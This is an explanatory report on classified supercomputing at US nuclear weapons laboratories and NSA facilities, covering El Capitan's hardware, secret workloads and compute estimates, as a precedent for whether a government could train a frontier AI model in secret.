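# Classified supercomputing at US national laboratories as a precedent for secret government AI

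## What classified computing is and what training a frontier model takes

Classified computing is the use of computers for work that a government keeps secret by law. In the United States, the best-known examples are at three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons: Lawrence Livermore in California, Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Their computers are among the fastest in the world, and the laboratories publicize the speeds but keep most of the calculations secret. When Lawrence Livermore unveiled El Capitan in 2024, it published a measured speed of 1.742 billion billion calculations a second.

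Classified supercomputing is relevant to AI because frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are about as capable as the best of their time, are trained on a similar kind of machine, with many thousands of processors working on one problem. This raises the question of whether a Western state could train such a model on computers it has not disclosed, or on a known computer whose use it keeps secret. Many proposals for regulating AI, or for verifying an international agreement about it, assume that outsiders can find out who is training large models. The weapons laboratories are the natural place to start examining this question because they have three decades of experience in keeping the work of very large computers secret.

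### Why weapons laboratories own giant computers

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The last, code-named Divider, took place underground in Nevada on September 23, 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider, 30 years later* (2022). Congress passed a moratorium the same year. The Senate later rejected a treaty that would have banned all nuclear explosions, but successive presidents kept to the moratorium. Donald Trump suggested in late 2025 that testing might resume, but that December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what, if anything, would change.

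By law, the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command assess the safety, reliability and performance of the nuclear stockpile every year and report to the President and Congress. Before 1992, a director who had doubts could ask for a test. *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* (2024), an in-house history published in Sandia Lab News, quotes Victor Reis, then the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programs, telling a workshop in 1994 that the laboratories had "a 10-year window" to build good enough simulations. If they missed it, the country would need to resume testing, which Reis thought would probably not be possible. The department set up a computing program for this purpose in 1995, and a year later Sandia and Intel's ASCI Red became the first machine to pass a trillion calculations a second. El Capitan is about 1.7 million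 times as fast as that.

Weapon simulations need fast computers because they divide the weapon into small cells and calculate, over many tiny time steps, how material, heat and radiation move between neighboring cells. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, so doubling the resolution takes about sixteen times as much arithmetic.

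Simulation was one of several replacements for nuclear testing. *The big science of stockpile stewardship*, in *Physics Today*, describes a move from "build and test" to a mixture of closer inspection of the warheads, new experiments and computer models. The experiments include subcritical ones, which produce no nuclear yield; the United States had conducted 34 of them under the moratorium by May 2024. In NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former NNSA chief scientist who helped run the program argues that the country now understands its weapons better than it did when it tested them, partly because the old tests used special instrumented devices and gave little insight into how or why a design worked. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who is skeptical of resuming tests, still counts the large number of past American tests as an advantage over Russia and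 China, along with better computers. The laboratories can check their models against the records of those tests.

The three laboratories had long competed with one another, but the computing program required them to share, under the slogan "One Program – Three Laboratories." One site houses a large machine, and staff from all three can use it. Los Alamos and Sandia jointly ran a computer named Trinity at Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos and Sandia employees can also apply for accounts at Livermore. The laboratories share an operating system that Livermore staff built. Auten and Epperly write in *The Road to El Capitan* that it lets administrators run El Capitan much as they run their other machines.

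### Classified networks, clearances and Restricted Data

A classified network is a computer network for secret information, kept separate from the internet and open only to people the government has vetted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has an open computing facility for unclassified work and a secure one that is "physically isolated" from it and may hold information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. El Capitan is in the secure facility, and a smaller machine, Tuolumne, is in the open one. The laboratory's *New Account Setup* also lists a third environment, a separate network called iSNSI with its own supercomputer, for secrets that do not concern nuclear weapons design. New users of the secure facility collect their first password in person or receive it by mail.

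Files can still enter a network isolated in this way. Livermore, for example, offers approved users a service for transferring files from the unclassified side to iSNSI, and a classified network would be of little use without such a route. Public software, public data and AI models can therefore end up on a classified machine.

A person needs a Q clearance to use the secure facility. A security clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that someone is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. The Energy Department has two kinds. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an L corresponds roughly to a Secret clearance at other agencies, and a Q to Top Secret. Under the rules in Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, the holder must also need the particular information for the job, so a Q clearance does not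 let a physicist browse everything on the machine.

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Its current definition comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The National Academies' *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) describes the department's doctrine that this information is "born classified," meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding so. Other secrets about defense and foreign affairs, which the law calls National Security Information, become classified only when an official decides they should be.

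A general-purpose AI model trained on public text does not meet the definition of Restricted Data, however capable it is. A government that wanted to keep it secret would have to classify it as National Security Information, and could run it on a network like iSNSI without using the weapons networks. A model trained on warhead designs would be different, because anyone able to query it might extract the designs.

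### What training involves

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into a prediction of the words that should follow. The numbers it multiplies by are called model weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training is the search for good values for these weights. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the computer starts with random weights and runs the model on a batch of text. It compares each predicted word with the word that comes next in the text, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the better direction and repeats this with the next batch, until it has covered a very large body of data, often a good part of the public internet.

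A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, which takes a small fraction of the compute (computing work) used in pretraining. They also have models practice on tasks with checkable answers and reinforce what succeeds, which can take far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Inference means running the trained model to get answers, and it does not change the weights.

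Livermore expects El Capitan to support "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data." That phrase could describe either a model the laboratory pretrained from scratch or a company's model the laboratory fine-tuned on its own reports. Only the first would be a precedent for a state making a frontier model by itself.

Copying a trained model is much easier than training one, because the weights are just files. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. A state can therefore put a frontier model on a classified network without paying to train it, by copying the files with the developer's consent or by stealing them.

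Pretraining cannot be done on a few machines, partly because of memory. Los Alamos National Laboratory will use Nvidia's Rubin chips in its next large computer, Mission, and its *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) lists 280 gigabytes of memory per chip. Four chips could just hold the one-terabyte model, but training needs several times more room because the computer must also store a correction for every weight and some record of earlier corrections. Time is the larger reason. The arithmetic would take one chip centuries, so developers divide each batch among thousands of chips. After every step, the chips must combine their corrections before any of them can go on, so one slow connection holds up the rest. Training chips therefore sit close together on very fast links. In one part of Mission, called Starlight, 72 chips share a single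 such network.

Inference is easier than pretraining to split between buildings, because different groups of chips can answer different questions without waiting for one another. A pretraining run can also be split between distant sites, but the sites need fast connections and the method is harder to get right.

Even with thousands of chips, a large training run takes weeks or months, long enough for some hardware to fail. Developers usually save the state of the run at intervals and restart from the last copy after a failure. Auten and Epperly describe the same practice for Livermore's weapons simulations, one of several that the two kinds of work share.

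### Counting compute

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second, and an exaflop is a billion billion FLOP per second. To compare collections of different chips, analysts convert each collection into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A thousand chips, each twice as fast as an H100, count as 2,000 H100-equivalents.

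Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (the leading developers' recent runs are many times larger). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of that speed. Then:

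- one H100 would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 800 years;
- 3,200 of them, linked together, would need about three months;
- 10,000 would need about 29 days.

Converting a supercomputer's capacity into H100-equivalents can mislead in two ways. First, the total doesn't show whether the chips are in one place, and ten thousand H100-equivalents spread over twenty sites are much worse for pretraining a model than ten thousand in one hall. Second, a chip's speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the computer keeps for each value. Errors build up over a long physics simulation, so supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 34 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and nearly 1,000 trillion at 16, and Los Alamos lists chips of the same generation at 4,000 trillion for 8-bit work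 that skips multiplications by zero. Dividing El Capitan's published 64-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed therefore makes El Capitan look many times weaker at AI than it is.

### Four things a state can keep secret

A government can hide a computer's existence, its size, what it runs, and what the work produces. A secret machine is a computer whose existence or size is not public, while a secret workload is secret work that may run on a well-known computer. The weapons laboratories specialize in secret workloads. In June 2026 Los Alamos published Mission's name, suppliers and chip types, and said the machine was due to move to classified work in March 2028. It also described one part, Sandstone, as suited to training models with more than 500 billion parameters (in practice, weights). That figure indicates how large a model would fit, but not how long a frontier training run would take,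 which also depends on the number of chips.

Some of the four are harder to hide than others. The machine's existence is hard to hide because a new building, its electricity supply and a large order of chips involve contractors and utilities, most of whom have no clearance. Its size is difficult to conceal once people know it exists, since the power supply limits what the building can hold. A workload leaves far fewer traces outside the laboratory. A laboratory can also disclose only part of it, as Livermore does when it names the warheads that El Capitan's simulations serve but withholds the simulations. The product of a training run is a file and some knowledge of what the model can do, and a state could keep both secret even after announcing the run.

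A program can also be secret from some people but not others. The members of Congress who approve its funding may know about it even if it never appears in a public budget, and a rival's intelligence service may know more about it than voters do.

A state could train a frontier model in secret on a publicly known machine or on a secret one. On a known machine it would only have to hide the workload, but anyone could use the machine's published size to calculate the largest run it could complete in a given time. A secret machine would have no published size, but the state would have to build it, power it and fill it with chips without attracting notice.

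## El Capitan: a public machine that runs secret work

El Capitan is the best-documented American case of a publicly known supercomputer used for secret work. Its builder, cost and chip count are public, but it has run on a classified network since March 2025.

### What the public knows about the hardware

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built El Capitan around AMD's MI300A chip. The machine cost $600 million and draws 30 megawatts, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*, an account of the dedication ceremony in January 2025. The MI300A combines in one package a CPU, which runs ordinary programs, and a GPU, which performs many simple calculations at once and does most of the computation in AI training. The two share 128 gigabytes of memory. Each node, or server, has four chips. Dryden and Van Essen (2025), in *ElMerFold*, a presentation by two Livermore researchers,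 count 11,136 nodes and therefore 44,544 chips.

The chips could reach a peak of 2.79 exaflops if they never had to wait for data or for one another. The 1.742 exaflops that Livermore published in November 2024 is the result of High Performance Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations at 64-bit precision. TOP500 uses this test to rank the world's fastest computers twice a year. A repeat run gave 1.809 exaflops, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and El Capitan kept the first place it had held since its debut. It lost that place in June 2026 to LineShine, a Chinese machine that reached 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The top ten did not change in November 2026, according to the news page that carries TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so El Capitan is still second.

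El Capitan leads a related TOP500 test, with 16.7 exaflops. In that test the computer does much of the arithmetic at lower precision and uses mathematical corrections to reach 64-bit accuracy. AI training also uses low precision, so the 16.7 figure is a better guide to the machine's value for AI than its 1.8-exaflop score, although the test involves solving equations, not training a model.

Details of the building are public too. Between March 2020 and May 2022 the laboratory raised the electricity supply of its computing center from 45 to 85 megawatts, according to *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025), a talk at a training program for supercomputer users. It also added a cooling tower, bringing cooling capacity to 28,000 tons, enough to remove roughly 98 megawatts of heat. The hall measures 48,000 square feet. Hill said the aim was to run two exascale machines (those exceeding one exaflop)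 at the same time. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts in its TOP500 test, so an outsider can see that the building could support another machine of its size.

Public sources give slightly different sizes for El Capitan. A benchmark page from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists 11,520 nodes, but the totals for chips, processor cores and memory on the same page are exactly those of 11,136 nodes. TOP500's core counts lead to other numbers. The ranking counts 252 cores per chip (24 in the CPU and 228 units in the GPU), or 1,008 per node. The debut entry, as reproduced by WikiChip, lists 11,039,616 cores and a peak of 2.746 exaflops, which works out to 10,952 nodes. The June 2026 entry lists 11,340,000 cores, or 11,250 nodes.

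| Figure | Nodes | Chips | Peak (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500, November 2024 | 10,952 | 43,808 | 2.75 |
| Dryden and Van Essen | 11,136 | 44,544 | 2.79 |
| TOP500, June 2026 | 11,250 | 45,000 | 2.82 |
| LLNL, total node count | 11,520 | 46,080, if every node has four | not given for this count |

The later TOP500 run used more nodes than the usual figure of 11,136, so the laboratory leaves some nodes out of its standard description. They may be spares, or nodes reserved for logins and debugging. The highest count is only about 5 percent above the lowest, so the difference would hardly change an estimate of what the machine could do for AI.

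### Why the laboratory publishes so much

Livermore could hardly have bought El Capitan in secret. It bought the machine through CORAL-2, a joint purchase with the Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories, whose large machines do mostly open science, and it had to tell competing suppliers what it wanted. It was also buying a chip that did not exist yet. In 2019 AMD's share of the data-center GPU market "rounded to zero," according to Sandia News, and no chip of this combined type had ever powered a production supercomputer. HPE and AMD assigned staff to work with the laboratories' programmers, Hill reports, and gave the laboratories early access to hardware under nondisclosure agreements. As recalled in ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025), HPE announced AMD's role just before the pandemic, about four years before the first nodes arrived.

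Congress is another reason the machine is public. The NNSA pays for El Capitan through its Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which it must justify each year in a public budget request. Members of Congress who are asked for hundreds of millions of dollars will want to know what the money buys, and the NNSA can easily explain a computer's size and speed without revealing anything about a warhead.

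Livermore enters the TOP500 voluntarily. Chinese institutions largely stopped submitting their best machines after 2023, according to TechSpot, and LineShine had not been announced before it appeared at the top of the list. A machine's absence from the ranking is therefore poor evidence that it does not exist. Livermore enters because a high place helps it and its suppliers. At the dedication, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that the knowledge from El Capitan would carry over to the company's AI business, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AI clusters used "basically the same building blocks." Keeping El Capitan's hardware secret would protect very little, because HPE sells the same design commercially. The Italian energy company Eni has one with the same chips, which ranks sixth on the TOP500.

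The laboratory also needs to recruit. In the talk, Hill described the weapons complex's workforce as new to the field, and Livermore competes with technology companies for programmers. It can show applicants the computer but not its weapons calculations. LLNL promotes the prizes that open research on El Capitan has won, including one for a tsunami warning system.

Publicizing El Capitan also serves nuclear policy. In Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025), Corey Hinderstein, then a senior NNSA official, called the machine a pivotal step toward keeping the stockpile reliable "without the need to resume underground nuclear testing." That argument persuades Congress, allies and rivals only if they know the machine exists and is fast.

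### What stays secret

The laboratory does not publish the weapons calculations, their input data, their results or how the machine's time is divided. Some information about the programs is public. Livermore names several of the simulation codes it has prepared for El Capitan, including Ares, for fluids and mixing, and MARBL, which it uses to model fusion experiments, and it publishes their performance on test problems. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that Ares ran a simulation with 97.5 billion cells on 2,048 nodes, with about four times the throughput of the laboratory's previous machine, Sierra, on 4,096 nodes. At the dedication, visitors saw a simulation of a shock wave hitting tin, with 139 billion cells.

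Outsiders can learn from such examples how much detail the codes can handle. The examples don't show what designers put into the same code to simulate a warhead, such as its dimensions, its materials and the records of old nuclear tests, or the results. The secrets are mostly in these inputs and outputs, and a program that has run in the open can move to the classified network without becoming secret itself.

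Livermore says little about who gets time on El Capitan. LeGendre and Bertsch mention a new process, the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign, which should let regular users obtain time with less paperwork, but they give no project names or shares of machine time. They also list more than a dozen tests that the laboratory ran before accepting the machine, including a neural-network benchmark, but not the results.

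El Capitan's stated purposes include weapons certification, fusion research, the behavior of materials under extreme conditions, nonproliferation and counterterrorism, according to LLNL's annual report (2026). HPE's announcement, *Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers world's fastest direct liquid-cooled exascale supercomputer El Capitan* (2024), also lists unclassified studies of climate change, power grids and drug discovery. Outsiders cannot work out from either list how many hours go to each purpose.

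### From delivery to the classified network

The first nodes arrived in March 2024 and the last in May. Administrators got access in June, and the first ordinary users followed on the laboratory's open network. After testing, Livermore formally accepted the machine in October and announced its speed in November. In December, officials told reporters on a press tour that El Capitan would join the classified network in mid-March (Salem 2024, *Wrap up*). At the January dedication, the laboratory let a ServeTheHome reporter take a phone into the machine room, where electronics are normally forbidden.

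LeGendre and Bertsch chart the jobs that users ran on El Capitan between January 1 and March 16, 2025, the last weeks before it switched to classified work. To certify that the machine was ready, the laboratory had to run at least three unclassified weapons-program codes on it and hold a review with Los Alamos and Sandia. The switch took place in March, and the first classified users were at work by July.

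An open period like this lets suppliers' engineers fix problems without clearances and scientists outside the weapons program help find faults by running large jobs. It also produces results that the laboratory can publish. The tsunami project and a large protein-folding project both ran during this period. Livermore had done the same with Sequoia, an earlier machine on which researchers ran record-setting open simulations using all 1,572,864 cores. After Sequoia switched to classified work, the NNSA announced the change publicly (*Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*).

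Livermore kept publishing performance figures after El Capitan moved to the classified side, and TOP500 listed the new measurement of 1.809 exaflops eight months later. The laboratory also kept announcing machines, including Lynx, which will serve the stockpile program among others and has been public since July 2025. Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) covered its start.

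Open research continues on Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design. It has 1,152 nodes and 4,608 chips, about a tenth of El Capitan's, and a peak speed of 288 petaflops. It ranked tenth in the world when it started. A third machine, RZAdams, has the same kind of nodes, and programmers from the three laboratories used it to prepare their codes before El Capitan was ready, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new TOP500 list*. If someone publishes how fast an AI model trains on one of Tuolumne's nodes, anyone can roughly estimate how fast it would train on one of El Capitan's.

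### What Livermore has said about AI on the machine

Livermore has said from the start that it would use El Capitan for AI. Hill lists AI training among the reasons the weapons program needed a machine this fast, along with finer resolution and better physics. The laboratory mostly uses AI to predict simulation results, rather than as a chatbot. It runs a simulation thousands or millions of times with slightly different inputs, then trains a neural network on the results so that the network can predict the outcome of a new case much faster than the simulation could. In a project called ICECap, Livermore combines such a network with full simulations to search for better fusion targets, and another algorithm picks which designs to simulate next. Dryden and Van Essen list "agent-driven design" among the new opportunities that AI has opened in national security.

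Language models also came up at the dedication, but officials were vague about them. Bradley Wallin, a deputy director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that it was "still exploring the full role AI will play." The most specific statement is a plan for AI assistants "trained on classified data," which the laboratory published with El Capitan's debut. The laboratory could pretrain or fine-tune a model, or it could use retrieval, in which a program finds relevant reports and inserts them into each question. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, although people often loosely describe the result as a model "trained on" their documents.

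The services Livermore offers its users point to retrieval and fine-tuning. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund 2026), a presentation to outside reviewers, describes open-weight language models, which anyone can download, running on the laboratory's own computers. Users can reach them from the open network, a restricted one and the classified facility. The laboratory also pays for each user to have some access to companies' leading models, but only for unclassified information. It provides clusters and ready-made software for those who want to "train or fine-tune AI models on unique lab data," and it can set up a searchable document collection for individual projects. So by April 2026 the classified facility already had language models developed elsewhere, and a staff member with classified documents could have built an assistant without any pretraining.

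Two published projects come closer to large-scale AI work on El Capitan. Dryden and Van Essen describe a run that used 10,800 nodes, or 43,200 chips, nearly the whole machine. It was meant to produce training data for OpenFold 3, an open model that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Laboratories have measured the shapes of only about 200,000 proteins, too few to train such a model well, so the team used the older OpenFold 2 to predict about 41 million more. The new model could then learn from these predictions too, a method called distillation. The machine produced about 2,400 structures a second, 72.9 percent of the speed perfect scaling would have given.

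This was inference, so the chips working on different proteins did not have to synchronize. The run shows that El Capitan can use almost all of its chips for AI at once, but not how well the connections between nodes would handle pretraining. Dryden and Van Essen estimated that training OpenFold 3 on all of El Capitan would take three days, compared with more than a week to generate the data. According to LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025), the protein work took place before the laboratory dedicated the machine to national security.

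The other project did train language models, though on a small scale. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia wanted to train one model together without sharing their data. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents and shares only the weights. A coordinating program combines the copies and sends the result back for another round. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how the teams continued pretraining Meta's open Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, on recent research papers. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026), the teams trained the models on two passes through a dataset of 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and used 64 MI300A chips for the largest model.

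As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. If the largest model went through the whole dataset twice, its training took 6 × 70 billion weights × 4 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 6,000 times higher.

It is also unclear how much of this work ran on El Capitan. *From Pilots to Production* presents El Capitan as Livermore's machine in the project, and insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) quotes Sandia researcher Chris Siefert as saying that the training software scaled well there. But Sandia's slides name RZAdams as Livermore's machine for the federated runs. The published speed measurements stop at 32 nodes, about 0.3 percent of El Capitan. Over that range, doubling the nodes almost doubled the speed,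 and the AMD chips matched Nvidia's H100 or slightly beat it. These results are encouraging for larger runs, but the difficulties of training on thousands of nodes mostly appear well above 32.

Outsiders can conclude from published material that El Capitan's hardware suits AI, that standard training software runs on its chips, and that the laboratories have people who know how to use it. They cannot tell whether Livermore has pretrained a large model since March 2025. The laboratory's published AI runs on nearly the full machine date from before the switch. Little would have been published since then in either case, because the laboratory would not publish classified training runs and need not say if there were none. *From Pilots to Production* calls its tests the "unclassified" experiments, which may mean that classified ones exist or are planned.

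Livermore's budget doesn't show how many of El Capitan's chips are training AI models, or what kind of models they are. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near the laboratory, argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that Livermore's AI work must be mostly about weapons because about 89 percent of the laboratory's requested 2027 budget is for nuclear weapons activities. That is a reasonable guess about the laboratory as a whole, but the budget also pays for staff, buildings and experiments.

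### Whether the precedent extends to general-purpose AI

El Capitan shows that the United States can routinely run secret work on more than 40,000 advanced chips. Livermore had already done this on a smaller scale with Sequoia, and Los Alamos plans to do the same with Mission. Keeping the work secret doesn't depend on hiding anything about the hardware, which features in press tours, conference talks and a twice-yearly world ranking.

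A secret general-purpose AI project would need to hide more than El Capitan does, because El Capitan's weapons mission is public. Livermore names the warheads that the machine will help to modernize, the W87-1 and the W93. Wallin told SIGNAL Media about managing the laboratory's nuclear weapons program and cited El Capitan as one of its main tools. Congress funds the work under its real name. The laboratory keeps the content of the calculations secret, but an employee reveals no secret by saying that El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons. If the machine were training a general-purpose model to rival those of the leading companies, disclosing that fact alone would reveal most of the secret.

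El Capitan is therefore a good precedent for an AI program that the government announces but runs in secret, with the models and results classified. It is a weaker precedent for a program whose existence the government conceals.

However, AI is already among El Capitan's announced purposes, and the published plan for AI assistants is loose enough to cover even a large model that Livermore pretrained from scratch. The laboratory could build one without saying anything false or announcing a new mission, and the public would have no particular reason to ask. The public mission would help hide such a project by explaining the machine, the power, the money and the presence of AI specialists.

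That cover would work better for a small run than a large one. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred chips would go unnoticed among the other jobs. A competitive pretraining run would need a large part of the machine for months, and the three laboratories share its time. Weapons scientists who lost their turns would notice, even if nobody told them the reason. They hold clearances and face prosecution if they disclose classified information, so the public might still learn nothing. But people outside the project team would know that something unusual was going on, and some of them would have a grievance.

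A general-purpose model would also have more potential users than a warhead simulation, whose results interest a small group of designers and the officials who assess the stockpile. Almost anyone who works with text or code could use the model, and a government that had spent months of El Capitan's time on one would want people in many offices to do so. Some of the infrastructure for sharing it already exists. LLNL (2026) describes a classified computing hub, housed mainly at Livermore, that lets sites across the weapons complex work together. But every new user would be another person who knew the model existed, and some would notice that it was not commercially available.

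## The NSA's computers at Oak Ridge and Fort Meade: machines that were not announced

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has used supercomputers for decades, but it does not enter them in the TOP500 or give reporters tours of them. The NSA has a reason to hide its hardware that does not apply to Livermore. People who know how fast a code-breaking machine is can choose encryption strong enough to defeat it, so publishing the speed would make the machine less useful.

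### A classified building beside an open supercomputer

In March 2012 the journalist James Bamford published a cover story in *Wired* about the NSA's new data center in Bluffdale, Utah. The article also described a secret computing program at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratory was already famous for Jaguar, an open machine for science. According to the laboratory, upgrades had raised Jaguar's speed from 26 trillion calculations a second in 2005 to 1,640 trillion (1.64 petaflops) in 2008.

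Former insiders whom Bamford did not name told him that a federal program to build much faster computers had split in 2004 into an open track and a secret one for the NSA. The secret track was housed on the same campus, in the Multiprogram Research Facility, or Building 5300. Bamford wrote that the building cost $41 million, covered 214,000 square feet, and had 318 staff and no sign on the door.

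The article claimed that the NSA had already built a machine faster than Jaguar and wanted an exaflop machine by 2018. Bamford thought the existing machine was probably similar in design to Jaguar but adapted for code-breaking. The claim that it was faster rested on a former senior intelligence official, who spoke of a breakthrough but gave no figure. In Democracy Now!'s *Exposed*, an interview from the same month, Bamford described a computer that the NSA was "working on to be the fastest computer in the world," which is a goal rather than a measured speed. Bamford's summary for IRE, an association of investigative journalists, gives the target as "zetaflop speeds" but explains this as a billion billion operations a second, which is an exaflop, a thousandth of a zettaflop.

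No official has publicly confirmed either claim. In 2022, Oak Ridge's unclassified computer Frontier became the first machine publicly known to pass an exaflop on the TOP500 test. If the NSA met its target, it did so about four years earlier.

Bamford also suggested that the breakthrough threatened the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. A faster computer alone could not have broken it. The standard's shortest key has 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and that rate is generous for an exaflop machine because each test takes many operations. If there was a breakthrough, it was probably a mathematical shortcut or an advance against weaker ciphers and badly chosen passwords.

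The building is easier to check than the computer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ten-Year Site Plan* (2007) names the Multiprogram Research Facility five years before the *Wired* article, and gives its completion date as 2007, a year later than Bamford does. The plan lists the building and a planned second one under arms control and nonproliferation. It names the NNSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency as customers for that work, but not the NSA, which is also missing from the plan's long list of abbreviations. The laboratory marked the plan for internal use only, but a copy ended up in a public web archive at the University of North Texas.

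Someone who found the plan would have learned that Oak Ridge had a new building with a vague name, but not whose computers were inside. Bamford told IRE that the article had revealed the complex "for the first time." That is fair for the NSA's role, but the plan had already disclosed the building.

The next year's plan, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Annual Lab Plan* (2008), went further and proposed a privately financed data center for "classified and unclassified" computing. The center was to have 260,000 square feet, 20 megawatts of power and cooling, and a first section ready in 2010. The plan also forecast an exaflop machine at Oak Ridge in 2018. In his article, Bamford described a project of the same name and size, the Multiprogram Computational Data Center, as the future home of the NSA's exaflop computer, and expected it to draw about 200 megawatts eventually. The laboratory's plan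 names no agency as the classified user, and the tenfold difference in power may reflect later phases.

Oak Ridge was a good place to hide a large computer because the site already had many other uses for electricity. The laboratory expected its demand to rise from 40 to 100 megawatts within two years of the 2007 plan, mainly for a large neutron source, other research facilities and more computing. Its unclassified work could also explain the chilled water, the deliveries from computer makers and the hiring of specialists.

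Oak Ridge National Laboratory is more open about its next classified building. Its brochure for possible contractors, *Government Computing Facility*, describes a data center of about 329,000 square feet with two computer halls and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The building will meet the intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. A laboratory notice puts the contract at $200 million, with an award expected in March 2027, and invites firms to an online briefing.

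Neither document names the agency paying for the building. The brochure calls it a "strategic partnership project," the Energy Department's term for work a laboratory does for an outside sponsor. The NSA is an obvious candidate, but nothing published links it to the project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's job advertisement *Senior HPC Engineer, Classified Computing* (2026) is for an engineer to design and run supercomputers for its Field Intelligence Operations Division.

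### Fort Meade and the construction budget

The NSA has its headquarters at Fort Meade, an Army base between Baltimore and Washington. In 2006 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the agency was close to the limit of its electricity supply there and could not install some new equipment, including two supercomputers. More computing would therefore need new buildings and power lines, which are hard to keep out of public budgets.

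Congress authorizes military construction base by base, and the Pentagon's request includes a form for each project with its location, cost and justification. The NSA's buildings go through this process because the agency is part of the Defense Department. Starting with the 2012 budget, the requests included a High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade, at a total cost of roughly $860 million over several years. When construction began in 2013, the trade press reported a power capacity of 60 megawatts, twice what El Capitan draws, and about 70,000 square feet of computer space.

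The construction budget covers the building but not the computers, which are usually more expensive. At El Capitan's price of about $20 million per megawatt, supercomputers drawing 60 megawatts would cost $1.2 billion. The NSA buys this equipment from its own classified budget, so outsiders know the building's maximum power supply but not how many chips use it.

The NSA barely tried to hide its data center in Bluffdale, Utah. Bamford put its size at a million square feet and its cost at $2 billion. In a report on the opening carried by WFDD, a public radio station, the agency's chief information officer, Lonny Anderson, said on the record, "We built it big because we could," and denied that the agency meant to become "Big Brother." The center mainly stores data, so its floor area is a poor guide to how much computing it can do.

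### WindsorGreen, a machine exposed by mistake

The third case, a computer called WindsorGreen, became known through a backup drive rather than a budget line. In December 2016 a security researcher using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found the drive at New York University, where anyone could open it without a password. It belonged to an institute run by the mathematicians David and Gregory Chudnovsky. The drive held hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a joint project of the university, the Defense Department and IBM, according to The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017). It also held David Chudnovsky's outgoing email, including messages to serving members of the military.

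The documents dated from 2005 to 2012, and their progress estimates implied that the machine would not be ready before 2014. They were confidential IBM papers with no classification markings, although some were stamped for government agencies only. Some jobs on the project required a top-secret clearance. The university removed the files after the researcher reported them.

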